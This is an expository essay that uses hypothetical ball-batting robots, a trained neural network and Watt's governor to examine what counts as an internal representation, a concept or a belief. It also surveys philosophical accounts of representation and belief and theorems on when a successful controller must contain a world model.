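# Tracking a ball without a concept of a ball: internal representation and belief in learned systems

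## Two ways to hit a ball

An internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for something outside it and can be wrong about it. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued over which states of people and animals count as representations. The argument now extends to machines, because engineers can train a machine to hit a ball or steer a car without specifying how it should do so, and they can infer very little about what happens inside it from good performance. People still describe such machines in mental terms, saying that a robot knows where the ball is, has a concept of a ball, or believes that one is coming. Whether any of these descriptions is literally true depends partly on what the terms require and partly on what the machine could be doing instead.

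Batting is a convenient example because there are at least two ways to do it, and they can look identical from the stands. According to Brantley and Körding, a baseball batter has a few hundred milliseconds to estimate whether to swing and how high. The example here is simpler and covers only when to swing. A ball of width D flies straight at a robot's camera at a constant speed v, and is now at distance z. The robot's bat takes 0.15 s to come round, so the robot has to start its swing when the ball is 0.15 s away, and it needs a way to detect that moment.

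### Timing the swing from the image

In the camera's image the ball spans an angle of about D/z, in radians. As the ball comes nearer the angle grows, at a rate of Dv/z². Divide the angle by its growth rate and the width cancels, along with one of the z's:

(D/z) ÷ (Dv/z²) = z/v

The time left before a ball arrives, or time to contact, is its distance divided by its speed. Psychologists write it τ, and *Traffic and the visual perception of space* (2009) credits the idea that people use it to a paper by Lee. Sebesta and Baillieul (2012), in *Animal-Inspired Agile Flight Using Optical Flow Sensing*, derive τ for a pinhole camera from the fact that image width multiplied by distance is constant. When the image grows by one per cent, the distance therefore shrinks by about one per cent. If the image grows by one per cent in 1.5 milliseconds, a ball moving at a steady speed will arrive in about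 150 milliseconds. This calculation doesn't require the ball's distance, speed or width. *Binary TTC* (2021) points out that the method works even when a vision system cannot estimate depth and speed separately.

A ball 0.073 m wide, roughly a baseball, is 6 m away and approaching at 40 m/s. It spans an angle of 0.0122 radians, which is growing at 0.0811 radians per second. Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives 0.15 s, so it is time to swing. A ball 0.22 m wide, roughly a soccer ball, is 3 m away and approaching at 20 m/s. Its angle is 0.0733 radians, growing at 0.489 radians per second. Both figures are about six times the baseball's, but the ratio is again 0.15 s.

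Neither quantity would do on its own. A robot that swung whenever the angle reached 0.0122 radians would go for the soccer ball at a distance of 18 m, three quarters of a second too soon. If it waited for the baseball's growth rate instead, it would swing at 7.4 m, still 0.22 s early. (People too react to the ratio rather than to either part of it, in ball hitting among other tasks, according to earlier experiments that *Biologically Inspired Collision Avoidance Without Distance Information* (2021) cites.)

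A robot that swings when the ratio falls to 0.15 s is a reactive controller. Its action depends only on its present or very recent input, and it stores no estimate of the world. It needs the recent input because it has to compare at least two frames of video to measure the growth rate.

The ratio gives the moment of arrival but not the height at which to hold the bat. For a ball that flies level at a height h above the camera's line of sight, the image sits at an angle of about h/z above the centre. Dividing that angle by the ball's angular size gives h/D, the height measured in ball widths. To convert this height to centimetres, the robot needs either the ball's width or a constant that its designer tuned to one kind of ball. A reactive controller for real batting would therefore contain slightly more information about balls than the timing rule does, but it would still have no record of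 where any particular ball is.

### Estimating where the ball is

A different robot has the same bat but works out the ball's position. With each frame it estimates the ball's distance z and approach speed v, stores both, and predicts that the ball will be at distance z − vt after t seconds. It swings when the predicted arrival is 0.15 s away. It could get the distance from two cameras set apart, or from one camera and an assumed width for the ball, since dividing the width by the ball's visual angle gives the distance. This method is close to the common lay account of how an athlete catches a ball, which the essay *Why don't more people talk about ecological psychology?* describes and rejects.

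Each number stored in this modelling controller is an explicit variable, an identifiable inner quantity that holds the value of one property and that later steps of the computation use as that value. Together, the numbers form a world model, an inner structure that corresponds to the state of the world. People use "world model" for both state models, which represent how things are now, and predictive models, which also represent how things change. The rule z − vt makes this model predictive, though only minimally.

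With the ball in plain view, the two robots swing at the same instant, at 6 m for the baseball and 3 m for the soccer ball. If the modelling controller has one camera and assumes that every ball is a baseball, it computes a distance of 1 m and a speed of 6.6 m/s for the soccer ball at 3 m, both a third of the true values. The errors cancel when it divides distance by speed, so it still swings on time. A well-timed swing therefore does not show that the represented distance is correct, even in a machine designed to represent distance.

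### Where the two robots part

Now suppose a screen hides the ball from the camera for 0.2 s, starting when the ball is 12 m away. This period is called an occlusion. At 40 m/s, the ball travels 8 m behind the screen and reappears 4 m away, with 0.1 s left.

*Computation of Object Approach by a Biophysical Model* (2011) calls the ratio a running estimation of the time left, and it works well as one, but only while there is an image. The ratio is 0.3 s when the ball vanishes behind the screen, and the moment to swing passes while the ball is hidden. When the ball reappears, the reactive controller measures 0.1 s, which is below its threshold, and swings at once. The bat arrives 0.05 s late, when the ball is already 2 m past it. The modelling controller still has its last estimate of the ball's distance and speed, 12 m and 40 m/s. It extrapolates from that estimate, starts its swing 0.15 s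 after the ball disappears, while the ball is still hidden, and hits it. Using an inner state while the thing it stands for has no effect on the sensors is called decoupling, and much of the later evidence depends on it.

In the opposite case, there is no ball, and a display 2 m in front of the camera shows a disc 2.4 cm wide whose width is growing at 16 cm per second. The disc's angular size and growth rate match those of the baseball at 6 m, so the reactive controller swings. The modelling controller's response depends on how it estimates distance. With two cameras, it places the disc at 2 m and finds that it is not approaching, so it doesn't swing. With one camera and an assumed width, it computes a ball at 6 m moving at 40 m/s and swings too. A swing at the disc is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a robot is merely reacting, because a robot with a model of the ball can also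 swing when that model is wrong.

When a ball is falling, a model improves the controller's timing only if it includes gravity. Suppose the camera points upwards and the ball is 0.75 m above it, falling at 5 m/s. The ratio gives an arrival time of 0.15 s, but the ball is speeding up and arrives in 0.133 s, so the reactive controller is 17 ms late. A modelling controller that assumes constant speed is equally late, while one that includes gravity is on time.

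### A reactive controller with one stored number

The occlusion test is not decisive, because the reactive controller can pass it with one added memory cell. While the ball is in view, the cell holds the current ratio. When the ball vanishes, the cell counts down with the clock, starting from 0.3 s in the example. After the ball has been behind the screen for 0.15 s, the count reaches the threshold, and the robot swings and hits the ball. Yet this countdown controller has no value for the ball's distance or speed, and it could not direct a second camera to the ball's current position.

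Other tests would separate the countdown controller from the modelling controller. In one, the whole robot rolls back 1 m on rails while the screen hides the ball. At 40 m/s, the ball then takes another 0.025 s to arrive. If the modelling controller registers its own movement, it can correct for this by dividing the extra distance by the ball's speed. The countdown controller has only the time to arrival, not the speed, so it cannot work out the delay and its bat comes round when the ball is still 1 m away.

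The countdown controller is not reactive in the strict sense. *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents* (Fox and Tishby, 2015) defines a reactive agent as one that bases its actions only on the most recent observation, and a retentive agent as one that can act on a memory it updates as observations come in. The paper also shows that the same behaviour counts as reactive if the boundary is redrawn so that the memory belongs to the environment, where the agent writes to it by acting and reads it by observing. For example, a robot with no internal memory could set an egg timer on the table whenever the ball disappears and look at the timer afterwards. It would hit the ball while acting only on its latest observation. Whether a system has an inner state for the ball therefore depends on what is counted as inside the system.

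The plain reactive controller has no variable for the ball's position, but it does contain information about the ball. The ratio is an inner quantity that concerns this ball's approach and limits where the ball can be at a given speed. When the ratio is 0.15 s, the ball may be 6 m away at 40 m/s or 3 m away at 20 m/s, but it can't be 6 m away at 20 m/s. If every pitch comes in at 40 m/s, an engineer who records the ratio can multiply it by 40 to get the exact distance at every moment, even though the machine never computes or uses that distance. Whether the ratio represents the time to contact or merely varies with it depends on what one requires of a representation, and philosophers disagree about that.

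### A trained network

Nobody can explain what every number in a trained neural network is for, as the designers of the robots described so far could for theirs. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. The weights are the network's parameters, and training is the search for good values. Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* compares this with fitting a simple formula that has two parameters, a and b, where a computer can calculate the best pair directly. For a large network, the computer has to search by gradient descent, which means repeatedly changing all the weights slightly in whichever direction improves the score.

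A batting network would take video frames as input and be scored on hits. Training produces a policy, the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The hand-built robots also have policies, but a person wrote them. The numbers the network computes between an input and an action are its activations. The example image classifier in Antikythera's *Learning* has 128 units in its second-to-last layer, so at that stage whatever the network has extracted from the picture takes the form of 128 numbers. All of them can be inspected, but none is labeled. In an interview with Persuasion, David Bau, who researches the inner workings of such systems, describes training as a process repeated billions of times until the network performs well, and says that how it does so internally is still a mystery.

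If the ball was in plain view on every training pitch, a reactive policy and a modelling policy would have earned the same score, so we can't tell from the score which one training produced. Gradient descent may find one more easily, and the designer might guess which. Adding screens to the training pitches would make a purely reactive policy less likely, but it would not rule out the countdown or the many mixtures that no engineer would think to write.

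Looking inside the network may not settle the question quickly either, because the network need not store the distance in any one place. The essay *Neural Categories* describes a small network that sorts objects into an invented category, "bleggs", but has no unit for whether an object is a blegg. The judgement exists only in the pattern that the whole network settles into. A ball's distance could be spread across a network in the same way, so failing to find a single unit that tracks it would be only weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

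### Concept and belief

The modelling controller tracks a ball without having a concept of a ball, as concepts are usually understood. A concept is a representation of a category that a system can use across many tasks and combine with other representations. The modelling controller has only a position and a speed, which it would assign just as readily to a pigeon flying at the camera. It cannot tell balls from pigeons, let alone connect the ball it is hitting with balls that roll or burst. A trained network might have more than this or less.

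Belief is harder to define. Roughly, a belief is a state of taking something to be true, which guides action accordingly. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question into internal representations and dispositions to act. The batting robots show that the same disposition can exist with different internal representations, or with none, since all of them are disposed to swing at the right moment while the ball is in view. Engineers also use the word in a technical sense, which can mislead. For Fox and Tishby, a belief is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, given what the agent has observed. An outsider can calculate this distribution from how often each state occurs with each observation, even for a purely reactive agent that doesn't store it.

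An ordinary belief might also lack a stored record. *Two challenges for ELK*, a post about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting one AI system to report what another takes to be true, argues that some of a system's beliefs may be only implicit in what it represents and how it uses those representations. A film viewer infers in much the same way that a few hours have passed between two scenes. The reactive controller is a very small example. It swings as though the ball will keep its present speed, but no number in it records that the speed is constant. The assumption is implicit in dividing one quantity by another and acting on the result. Theories of belief differ on whether this is enough to count as a belief.

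## What would make an inner state stand for the ball

One could argue that a batting robot has no inner state standing for the ball by showing that it doesn't need one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued along these lines in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). Robots of the time usually built a description of their surroundings and planned a route through it before moving. Brooks's robots instead had layers of simple circuitry that connected sensors more or less directly to motors. One layer steered away from obstacles, and another made the robot wander when nothing was in the way. The robots got around without a central description of the room because they could sense the room again whenever they needed to. The reactive controller likewise senses the ball again instead of relying on a stored description of it.

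Brooks allowed representations that are partial models of the world, although his title, *Intelligence without Representation*, suggests that he wanted none. He later said that critics had misread him, and a historical article with the same title quotes his clarification. He had rejected explicit representations of goals, and also the traditional scheme in which a machine keeps an entry for each object and follows it over time. The modelling controller's two numbers for a single ball might be a partial enough model for him to allow. A robot that manages without a model shows only that the task doesn't require one, so a trained network might still have one.

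### The angle of the governor's arms

In 1995, the philosopher Timothy van Gelder argued that James Watt's centrifugal governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, has no representation of speed at all. The engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle that carries two hinged arms with a metal ball at the end of each. When the spindle speeds up, the arms rise and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. Van Gelder denied that the arm angle represents speed, even though it looks like an obvious candidate. He contrasted Watt's device with an imaginary computational governor that has an explicit variable for speed. This governor measures the speed, compares it with a target, calculates the change in steam pressure needed and adjusts the valve.

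At a steady speed the angle and the speed go together exactly. If the arms have length l and the spindle turns at ω radians per second, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical where

cos θ = g/(lω²)

and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Arms 0.3 m long settle at 45° when the spindle turns at about 65 revolutions per minute, and at 60° when it turns at about 77.

Van Gelder had four objections to calling the angle a representation. First, engineers explain the governor without using the word. Second, correlation alone doesn't make one thing represent another. Third, angle and speed properly correlate only when the speed is steady, because the arms take time to move. If the spindle jumps to 77 revolutions per minute, the rising arms pass through 50°, the angle at which they would settle at 68. The fourth objection, which he thought the deepest, was that angle and speed continuously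 determine each other, a relationship too intricate to describe as one thing standing for another.

Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), replies that the angle of the governor's arms represents the flywheel's speed because of how the valve uses it. The speed cannot move the valve directly, so the designer added arms to put it into a form that the valve linkage could use. Anyone explaining the governor would begin by pointing out that the arms register the speed, whatever word they used for it. On this account, representation involves what is represented, a state that carries information about it, and a user that acts on that state. Because the arms lag, they misrepresent the speed slightly, but believers in representation have always allowed for misrepresentation. Bechtel also sees no reason why a state can't stand for something that it helps to change.

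By this standard, the reactive controller also has a representation. Its ratio carries information about the time to contact, and the mechanism that starts the swing uses that information. Van Gelder's deepest objection doesn't apply here, because swinging the bat doesn't affect the ball until they meet.

Van Gelder and Bechtel agree on how the governor works, so further experiments on it would not settle their dispute. They seem to disagree about how much a state must do to count as a representation. Bechtel comes close to saying this when he calls the arm angle a very low-level representation and suggests that van Gelder may really be objecting to richer ones, such as concepts.

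### Covariation and function

The least demanding criterion is covariation, in which the inner state changes reliably with the thing outside, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer changes with temperature. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought states carry information this way, but he didn't think this was enough for representation. In a league where every pitch travels at 40 m/s, the reactive controller's ratio covaries perfectly with both the time to contact and the ball's distance, so covariation gives no reason to say it represents one rather than the other. Covariation also doesn't explain how a state could misrepresent something. Smoke is a sign of fire, but smoke from a theatre's smoke machine isn't a false representation of a fire.

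Scientists often use "represents" in a weak sense, so a claim that some activity "represents the ball" may mean only that the activity covaries with the ball. In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, Middlebrooks (2025) interviews Luis Favela and Edouard Machery, who surveyed about 800 philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists. The researchers described brain activity recorded while a person looked at pictures, and asked whether it represented what was in the picture. Many answers were near the middle of the scale. Respondents were also very reluctant to say that the brain had misrepresented anything, even when the response to a house was activity typical of faces. Favela and Machery concluded that the field conflates representations with natural signs, such as smoke as a sign of fire.

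Dretske also required that the state have the function of indicating something. On his account, a state acquires this function when a process such as learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates. The state can then be wrong, just as a heart can fail to pump. Ruth Millikan separates function from reliability even more sharply. In an example that Bechtel discusses, an instrument built to detect radiation leaks gives only false alarms because no leak ever occurs, yet its alarms still represent leaks.

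The function test allows a state to be wrong, but it can leave uncertain what the state represents. Researchers in 1959 found cells in a frog's retina that fire when a small dark shape moves across the frog's view. The frog snaps at such shapes, which are usually bugs. Bechtel thinks the cells are bug detectors, not detectors of small moving shapes, because the frog uses their signal to catch food. The expanding disc on a display in front of the robot's camera raises the same question. If the ratio's function is to indicate time to contact, the reactive controller misrepresents the disc as about to arrive. But the ratio is accurate, though unhelpful, if its function is only to indicate how fast an image is growing relative to its size.

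For hand-built robots, the designer's purpose mostly settles what an inner state represents. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) offers a way to settle it without a designer. Shea looks at the tasks that evolution or learning has shaped a system to perform, and assigns its inner states the content that explains how it succeeds at them. The reactive controller hits both the baseball and the soccer ball because the bat takes a fixed time to swing and the ratio gives the time left before contact. The balls are at different distances when it swings, so distance does not explain the hits. On this reasoning, the ratio represents time to contact.

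Use can also change what a state represents. Daniel Dennett imagines moving a vending machine built for American quarters to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. In America, the state that releases a drink meant that a quarter had gone in, and a Panamanian coin would have triggered it by mistake. After some years in Panama, it seems more sensible to say that the state means the local coin. The same could happen to the modelling controller with one camera and a built-in assumption that every ball is a baseball. On a soccer field, its stored distances are all a third of the true ones, yet it swings on time. If its new owners keep it because its timing is right and never correct the assumed width, it becomes unclear whether the stored number is still a wrong distance in metres or now a correct one in some other unit.

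A natural suggestion is that training gives a network's inner states their function, since gradient descent keeps whatever improves the score. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference abstract, questions whether this is straightforward. Most theories of representation rely mainly on natural selection, and it is unclear whether training a network is the kind of learning that can replace it. The abstract also raises the concern that current systems learn mostly from texts and photographs that people made, so their inner states might represent only human representations of the world. This concern applies less to a network that receives video of real pitches and moves a real bat than to a language model.

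### Triggers and maps

William Ramsey objects in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that a state can pass the function test without representing anything. For example, a builder installs a pressure mat in front of an automatic shop door to close a circuit when someone stands on it, yet describing the mat as a switch seems to leave nothing out. Ramsey argues that a state that responds reliably to a condition and triggers a response is a causal relay, and that calling it a representation adds nothing to the explanation.

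The reactive controller is vulnerable to this objection. Its ratio takes many values as the ball approaches, but the bat mechanism responds to only one of them, 0.15 s. A defender could reply, in Bechtel's spirit, that we need to know that the ratio equals the time to contact to understand why the switch closes at a useful moment. That is true, but it may explain only why the designer chose this switch, since the optics explain the timing.

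Ramsey thinks some inner states do count as representations because they work like maps or models. Paweł Gładziejewski and others have turned this idea into four conditions for what they call structural representation. The state's parts or successive values must preserve some of the relations among the things they stand for, as distances on a map preserve distances on the ground. The system must use this correspondence to guide its action. The state must be able to decouple from what it stands for, as the modelling controller's state does when the ball is hidden. Finally, the system itself must be able to detect when the state is wrong. The standard example is a rat whose place cells, brain cells that respond to particular locations, help it plan a route through a maze. Defenders usually offer the conditions as sufficient for representation, so a state that fails one might still represent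 in some other way.

| Condition | Reactive controller | Countdown controller | Modelling controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural correspondence | With time left | With time left | With distance as it changes |
| Guides action | One value only | Yes | Yes |
| Works without the ball in view | No | Yes | Yes |
| Error the system can detect | No | Not as built | Not as built |

The trained network has no column because the answers depend on what training produced. The modelling controller is supposed to be the clear case, but it fails the last row because, when the ball comes out from behind the screen, it replaces its old estimate with a new one without comparing them. Suppose the ball slows to 30 m/s behind the screen. After 0.2 s the controller's prediction is 4 m and the ball is at 6 m. Adding one subtraction would give the controller a 2 m error signal, which it could use to correct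 its assumptions for later pitches, though not for this one, because the bat is already moving. A machine that never checks its estimate has no way of treating it as something that could be wrong, so this subtraction decides whether the stored distance counts as a structural representation, odd as that seems.

Once the ball is hidden, the countdown controller meets the same criteria as the modelling controller, although it stores only one number. The successive values of its count, say 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, have the same order and spacing as the times left before the ball arrives. The count determines when the bat moves, even with no ball in view. Comparing the count with the new ratio when the ball reappears would give the controller an error signal too.

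If the ball dropped to the ground behind the screen, both the count and the modelling controller's prediction would continue unchanged. The count follows the clock, and the prediction, z − vt, depends only on the last estimate and the clock. Anyone who disqualifies the countdown because it no longer responds to the ball therefore has to disqualify the modelling controller as well.

A better objection is that the conditions are too permissive. Artillery crews used to cut a fuse to burn for a shell's expected time of flight. The remaining length of a burning fuse corresponds to the time left and determines when the shell bursts, and the fuse works without sensing the target. Few people would say that the fuse represents the target's approach. A defender of structural representation can accept the fuse as a very poor representation or insist on the error condition, which both the fuse and the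 unmodified countdown fail.

If the countdown represents anything, it represents the time until the ball arrives, not the ball's position. So a successful swing at a hidden ball is good evidence that the system stores some state, but it does little to show that the state stands for where the ball is.

### What carries the content

Philosophers distinguish the content of a representation, which is what it represents, from its vehicle, the physical or computational thing that carries the content. The count of 0.15 s could be stored in a memory cell in the robot or on the egg timer on the table. The content would be the same, but with the egg timer the vehicle would be outside the robot.

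Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks often blur this distinction, according to the interpretability post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. They use "feature" sometimes for a property of the input, such as fur in a photograph, and sometimes for the part of the network that responds to it. The two meanings lead to different research questions. Researchers can ask what the batting network represents, which could be distance, time to contact or just the size of a patch of pixels, or they can ask which activations carry that content. The vehicle might be a single unit or a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of many units' activations.

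Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers who find a candidate vehicle must also show that it has a definite causal role in what the network does, because a representation is something that the system exploits. In addition to scores for success at the task, they want behavioural tests designed to reveal patterns characteristic of a particular algorithm. The robot on rails is a test of this kind, since the countdown and modelling controllers give different results.

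They also doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts. The batting example supports this doubt. A controller could store the ball's distance and the time to contact but not its speed. Suppose the stored values are 12 m and 0.3 s when the ball disappears. If the robot then rolls back 1 m, the controller can multiply the time by 13/12 to get the correct new time, 0.325 s. It passes the rail test, as the modelling controller does. An engineer who describes it in terms of distance and speed would predict its behaviour perfectly, even though no single part of it stores the speed.

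Frances Egan, one of the philosophers on Middlebrooks's panel, would take the doubt about contents further. On her deflationary view, a theory of how a mechanism works specifies the mathematical function the mechanism computes and the physical process that computes it. Saying that a number represents distance is a gloss, a way of connecting the mathematics to the task that interests the scientist. The modelling controller's code fits this view quite well. The same program can correctly work out that a tank holding 12 litres and draining at 40 litres a minute will be empty in 0.3 minutes, because its arithmetic is the same whether the 12 is in metres or litres.

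A supporter of Dretske or Shea will answer that the robot's camera, task and history make the 12 represent a distance. Egan can accept these facts and say that they make the gloss appropriate, but that the machine would run the same way without it.

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, suggests asking how representational language helps scientists before asking what representation is. Someone who found an unfamiliar computer on a beach would probably think of its voltages as standing for ones and zeros, and would then use logic to work out how the parts fit together. Similarly, an engineer who supposes that a number inside the batting network stands for distance can then look for a number that behaves like speed and a step that combines the two. This approach can lead to discoveries about the network's causal structure without a settled definition of representation,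 but it does not by itself justify conclusions about minds. Rosa Cao, another member of Middlebrooks's panel, is content for neuroscientists to keep calling neural activity a representation, as long as nobody mistakes this for an explanation of mental representation.

### Content with no vehicle of its own

Some content is tacit, meaning that it seems to have no particular vehicle. Dennett reports a conversation with the designer of a chess program who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program's code or stored data explicitly represented this. The tendency came from the way its many explicit calculations worked together.

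The reactive controller's assumption that a ball keeps its speed is also tacit, and an engineer who knows about it can likewise use it to predict that the robot will swing late at a falling ball. In practice, explicit content is easier to change. If a modelling controller stores gravity as 9.8 m/s², the engineer could replace that value with 1.6 before sending the controller to the Moon. To make the reactive controller expect any acceleration, the engineer would have to rewrite its rule.

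It would be silly to say that a falling stone tacitly assumes gravity. Unlike the stone, the robots have a task, so an assumption can help them succeed or make them fail. Even so, tacit content is much easier to attribute than explicit content, and harder to refute by examining the network. A network may tacitly assume that the ball moves at a constant speed even if we find no number for that speed inside it.

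### From representation to concept

Having a concept of a thing takes more than representing it. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed a test that philosophers call the generality constraint. A thinker who can think that the ball is near and that the bat is heavy must also be able to think that the ball is heavy and that the bat is near, because the thoughts have parts that the thinker can recombine.

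Suppose the modelling controller also stores the weight of its bat and uses it to set the motor's power. It has one number for the ball's distance and another for the bat's weight. It still can't represent the ball as heavy, because the only step that reads a weight treats it as the weight of the bat. The engineer could add a table with a row for each object and a column for each property, which would provide a place to store the ball's weight. To represent the ball as heavy, the robot would also need some way to estimate that weight and some use for the result, such as swinging harder at a heavier ball.

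Evans meant the constraint as a condition on thought, and he held that perception can carry information about the world without meeting it. The modelling controller's failure to meet it is therefore evidence against its having a concept of a ball, but not against its representing the ball's distance. The modelling controller is also an intermediate case, because it can combine the ball's distance with its own movement on the rails, which the countdown controller can't do.

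### Three accounts of belief

For Jerry Fodor, whether a robot believes that the ball is behind the screen depends on what is inside the robot. He held that to believe something is to have a sentence in a kind of mental language that means it and plays the right part in reasoning and action. The sentence needs parts that recur in other sentences, much as Evans's constraint requires. The modelling controller's two numbers are not obviously a sentence.

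Eric Schwitzgebel treats belief as a pattern of dispositions. Someone who believes there is a ball behind the screen will tend to reach behind it if they want the ball, to say yes if asked whether a ball is there, and to feel surprised if the screen lifts and nothing is there. People can match this pattern more or less closely, so in some cases it is neither quite right nor quite wrong to say that they believe. The inner mechanism matters only for the dispositions it produces. All the hand-built robots do badly by this standard, because swinging a bat is only a small part of the pattern. Requiring felt surprise might exclude machines altogether, though someone could adopt a version of the view that leaves feelings out.

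For Dennett, a system has beliefs if an observer can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it does what is rational given its beliefs and goals. He calls this the intentional stance, and he thinks it picks out real patterns that an observer could miss. He applies it even to very simple devices such as thermostats, where it adds little to a description of the mechanism. It is slightly more useful for the modelling controller. Someone who knows nothing of the code can assume that the controller believes a ball is coming and wants to hit it, and can then predict that it will swing at a hidden ball and that the single-camera version will swing at a disc on a display.

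These accounts disagree most clearly about machines slightly different from those described so far. One example would be a batting robot that does nothing but store sentences in a formal language, such as "ball 1 is behind screen 1", and derive its swings from them by logical inference. Fodor would have good reason to credit it with a belief about the ball. Schwitzgebel would have hardly any, since the robot does not search for the ball or answer questions about it. Dennett could say it has a belief in the modest sense that a thermostat does, but he would gain little by doing so.

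Suppose a trained network controls a full robot body that bats, fetches lost balls, warns bystanders to duck and answers questions about where the ball went. Nobody has found anything like a sentence inside the network. Dennett would count the robot as a believer, and it has most of the dispositions that Schwitzgebel associates with belief, at least if feelings are left out. Fodor would have to withhold judgement. If engineers then examined the whole network and showed that it had no sentence-like states, he would have to say that the robot had no beliefs about the ball, but Schwitzgebel and Dennett would have little reason to change their minds.

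## Theorems on when a successful controller must contain a model

Hitting a ball in plain view does not require a model of the ball, since the reactive controller does it as well as the modelling controller. A more demanding kind of success might guarantee that a batting network contains a model, and engineers would then not have to search for one. Theorists have been trying to prove such a guarantee since 1970. Their theorems differ in what counts as success and, more importantly, in what counts as a model.

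### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a regulator whose actions combine with events in some system to fix an outcome. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a passing pheasant. Each event in the system has a fixed probability, and a regulator is defined by how likely it is to take each action given each event. They measure its success by the entropy of the outcomes,

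H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it grows as outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator makes it as small as possible.

Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event with two different actions that lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from one action to the other makes one outcome more common and the other rarer. In at least one direction, this shift makes the outcomes more uneven and lowers their entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All the actions that an optimal regulator uses for a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can always use just one of them without doing worse. This gives the theorem that the simplest optimal regulator takes exactly one action for each event in the system, which means that its action is a function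 of the system's state.

In a batting version, pitches are either fast or slow, and the robot hits the fast ones by swinging early and the slow ones by swinging late. A robot that matches its swing to the pitch always hits, so its outcomes have zero entropy. If it has two grips that work equally well and chooses between them at random, it is still optimal, but its action is no longer a function of the pitch. Conant and Ashby allow for such regulators and call them unnecessarily complex. They therefore proved less than the word "every" in their title implies.

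The word "model" is more troublesome. Conant and Ashby consider several things people call models, from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map, and find no natural boundary around them. They admit that it might seem possible to make almost any claim true by adjusting the definitions. They settle on calling a regulator a model when its actions are the system's events seen through a mapping. But a robot that never swings also has a constant outcome, a miss, and its action is a constant function of the pitch. By the theorem's standard, it is an optimal regulator and a model of the pitching. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *General agents contain world models* and do not accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

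John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), suggests that the original paper on the theorem may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a mathematics paper. People who make a model usually try to reconstruct the values of a system's variables, but the theorem does not require a regulator to do that internally. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main theorem correct but trivial.

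Wentworth repairs the theorem by adding an information bottleneck, which limits how much of its observations the regulator can carry forward. Under fairly general conditions, he argues, an optimal regulator that is also as small as possible must then build a model internally. Suppose a robot watches the first half of a pitch, compresses what it saw into a memory, and only then learns whether its task is to hit the ball, catch it or duck. If two sightings leave different odds on where the ball is, then with a wide enough range of tasks, some task will call for a different action after each, and a robot whose memory merged the two sightings would do badly at it. Sightings that leave the same odds never need different actions, so the smallest adequate memory merges them and has one state for each set of odds about the ball. This memory is a state model, which a later step uses to choose the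 action. The result depends on the robot not knowing its task in advance. If it knew from the start that it only had to hit the ball, it could keep just the countdown.

### The internal model principle

In 1976, Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published a related result in control engineering, the internal model principle. The model it requires is easier to locate in a machine. The principle applies to controllers that must remove an error completely, even when the machinery differs slightly from its design. Such a controller must include a part that can generate the same kind of signal as the one it is following or resisting.

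Suppose a motorised camera keeps a ball in view by turning at 5 degrees per second for every degree the ball is off centre. If the ball moves across the view at a steady 10 degrees per second, the camera settles into a constant lag of 2 degrees, because only then does it turn as fast as the ball. An integrator can remove this lag. It is a memory that adds up the error over time and sends the scaled total to the motor. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, and at that point the integrator alone supplies the full 10 degrees per second. With no further error, it would keep supplying that speed for as long as the ball kept moving steadily.

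The engineer could have programmed in the 10 by hand, but then a lag would return whenever the motor was a little weak or the ball came at a different speed. The camera needs the integrator to cope with such differences. The stored number matches the ball's angular speed, which makes it a small predictive model of steady motion. This model fails when the ball's angular speed keeps rising, and tracking such a ball requires a second integrator.

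This conclusion is stronger than Conant and Ashby's, but it depends on the task. A camera following a ball must bring its error to zero and hold it there, which a single swing of a bat doesn't require. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) say that attempts to extend Conant and Ashby's idea often need strong assumptions, and give the internal model principle as an example.

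### Beliefs that an observer can assign

Virgo and colleagues need almost no assumptions because they define "model" differently. Their agent has internal states. Each state determines an action, and each sensor reading moves the agent to its next state. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. For a thermostat, these might be all the combinations in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set of good combinations that it and its environment never leave once they start in it.

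They prove that an observer can then interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates as sensor readings come in. The beliefs are lists of possibilities, without probabilities. One natural way to assign them is to pair each agent state with all the environment states that accompany it in the chosen set. For example, the countdown controller may have a count of 0.10 s while the ball is behind the screen. In the combinations from which the controller goes on to hit, this count accompanies every ball that is 0.10 s from arrival, including one 4 m away at 40 m/s and one 2 m away at 20 m/s. An observer can say that the controller believes the ball will arrive in 0.10 s. One hundredth of a second later, the count is 0.09 s and all of those balls are 0.09 s away, so the assigned belief is still right.

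The model may also be trivial. A robot that holds a wide board across the path of every pitch needs only one inner state, so the belief that an observer assigns to it never changes. In Virgo and colleagues' view, the many simple machines that do their jobs with no apparent model do have one, but it may be trivial in this way. The theorem also covers agents that regulate only themselves. An animal that keeps its body temperature steady counts as having a model of its surroundings, even though the observer's standard of success concerns the animal alone.

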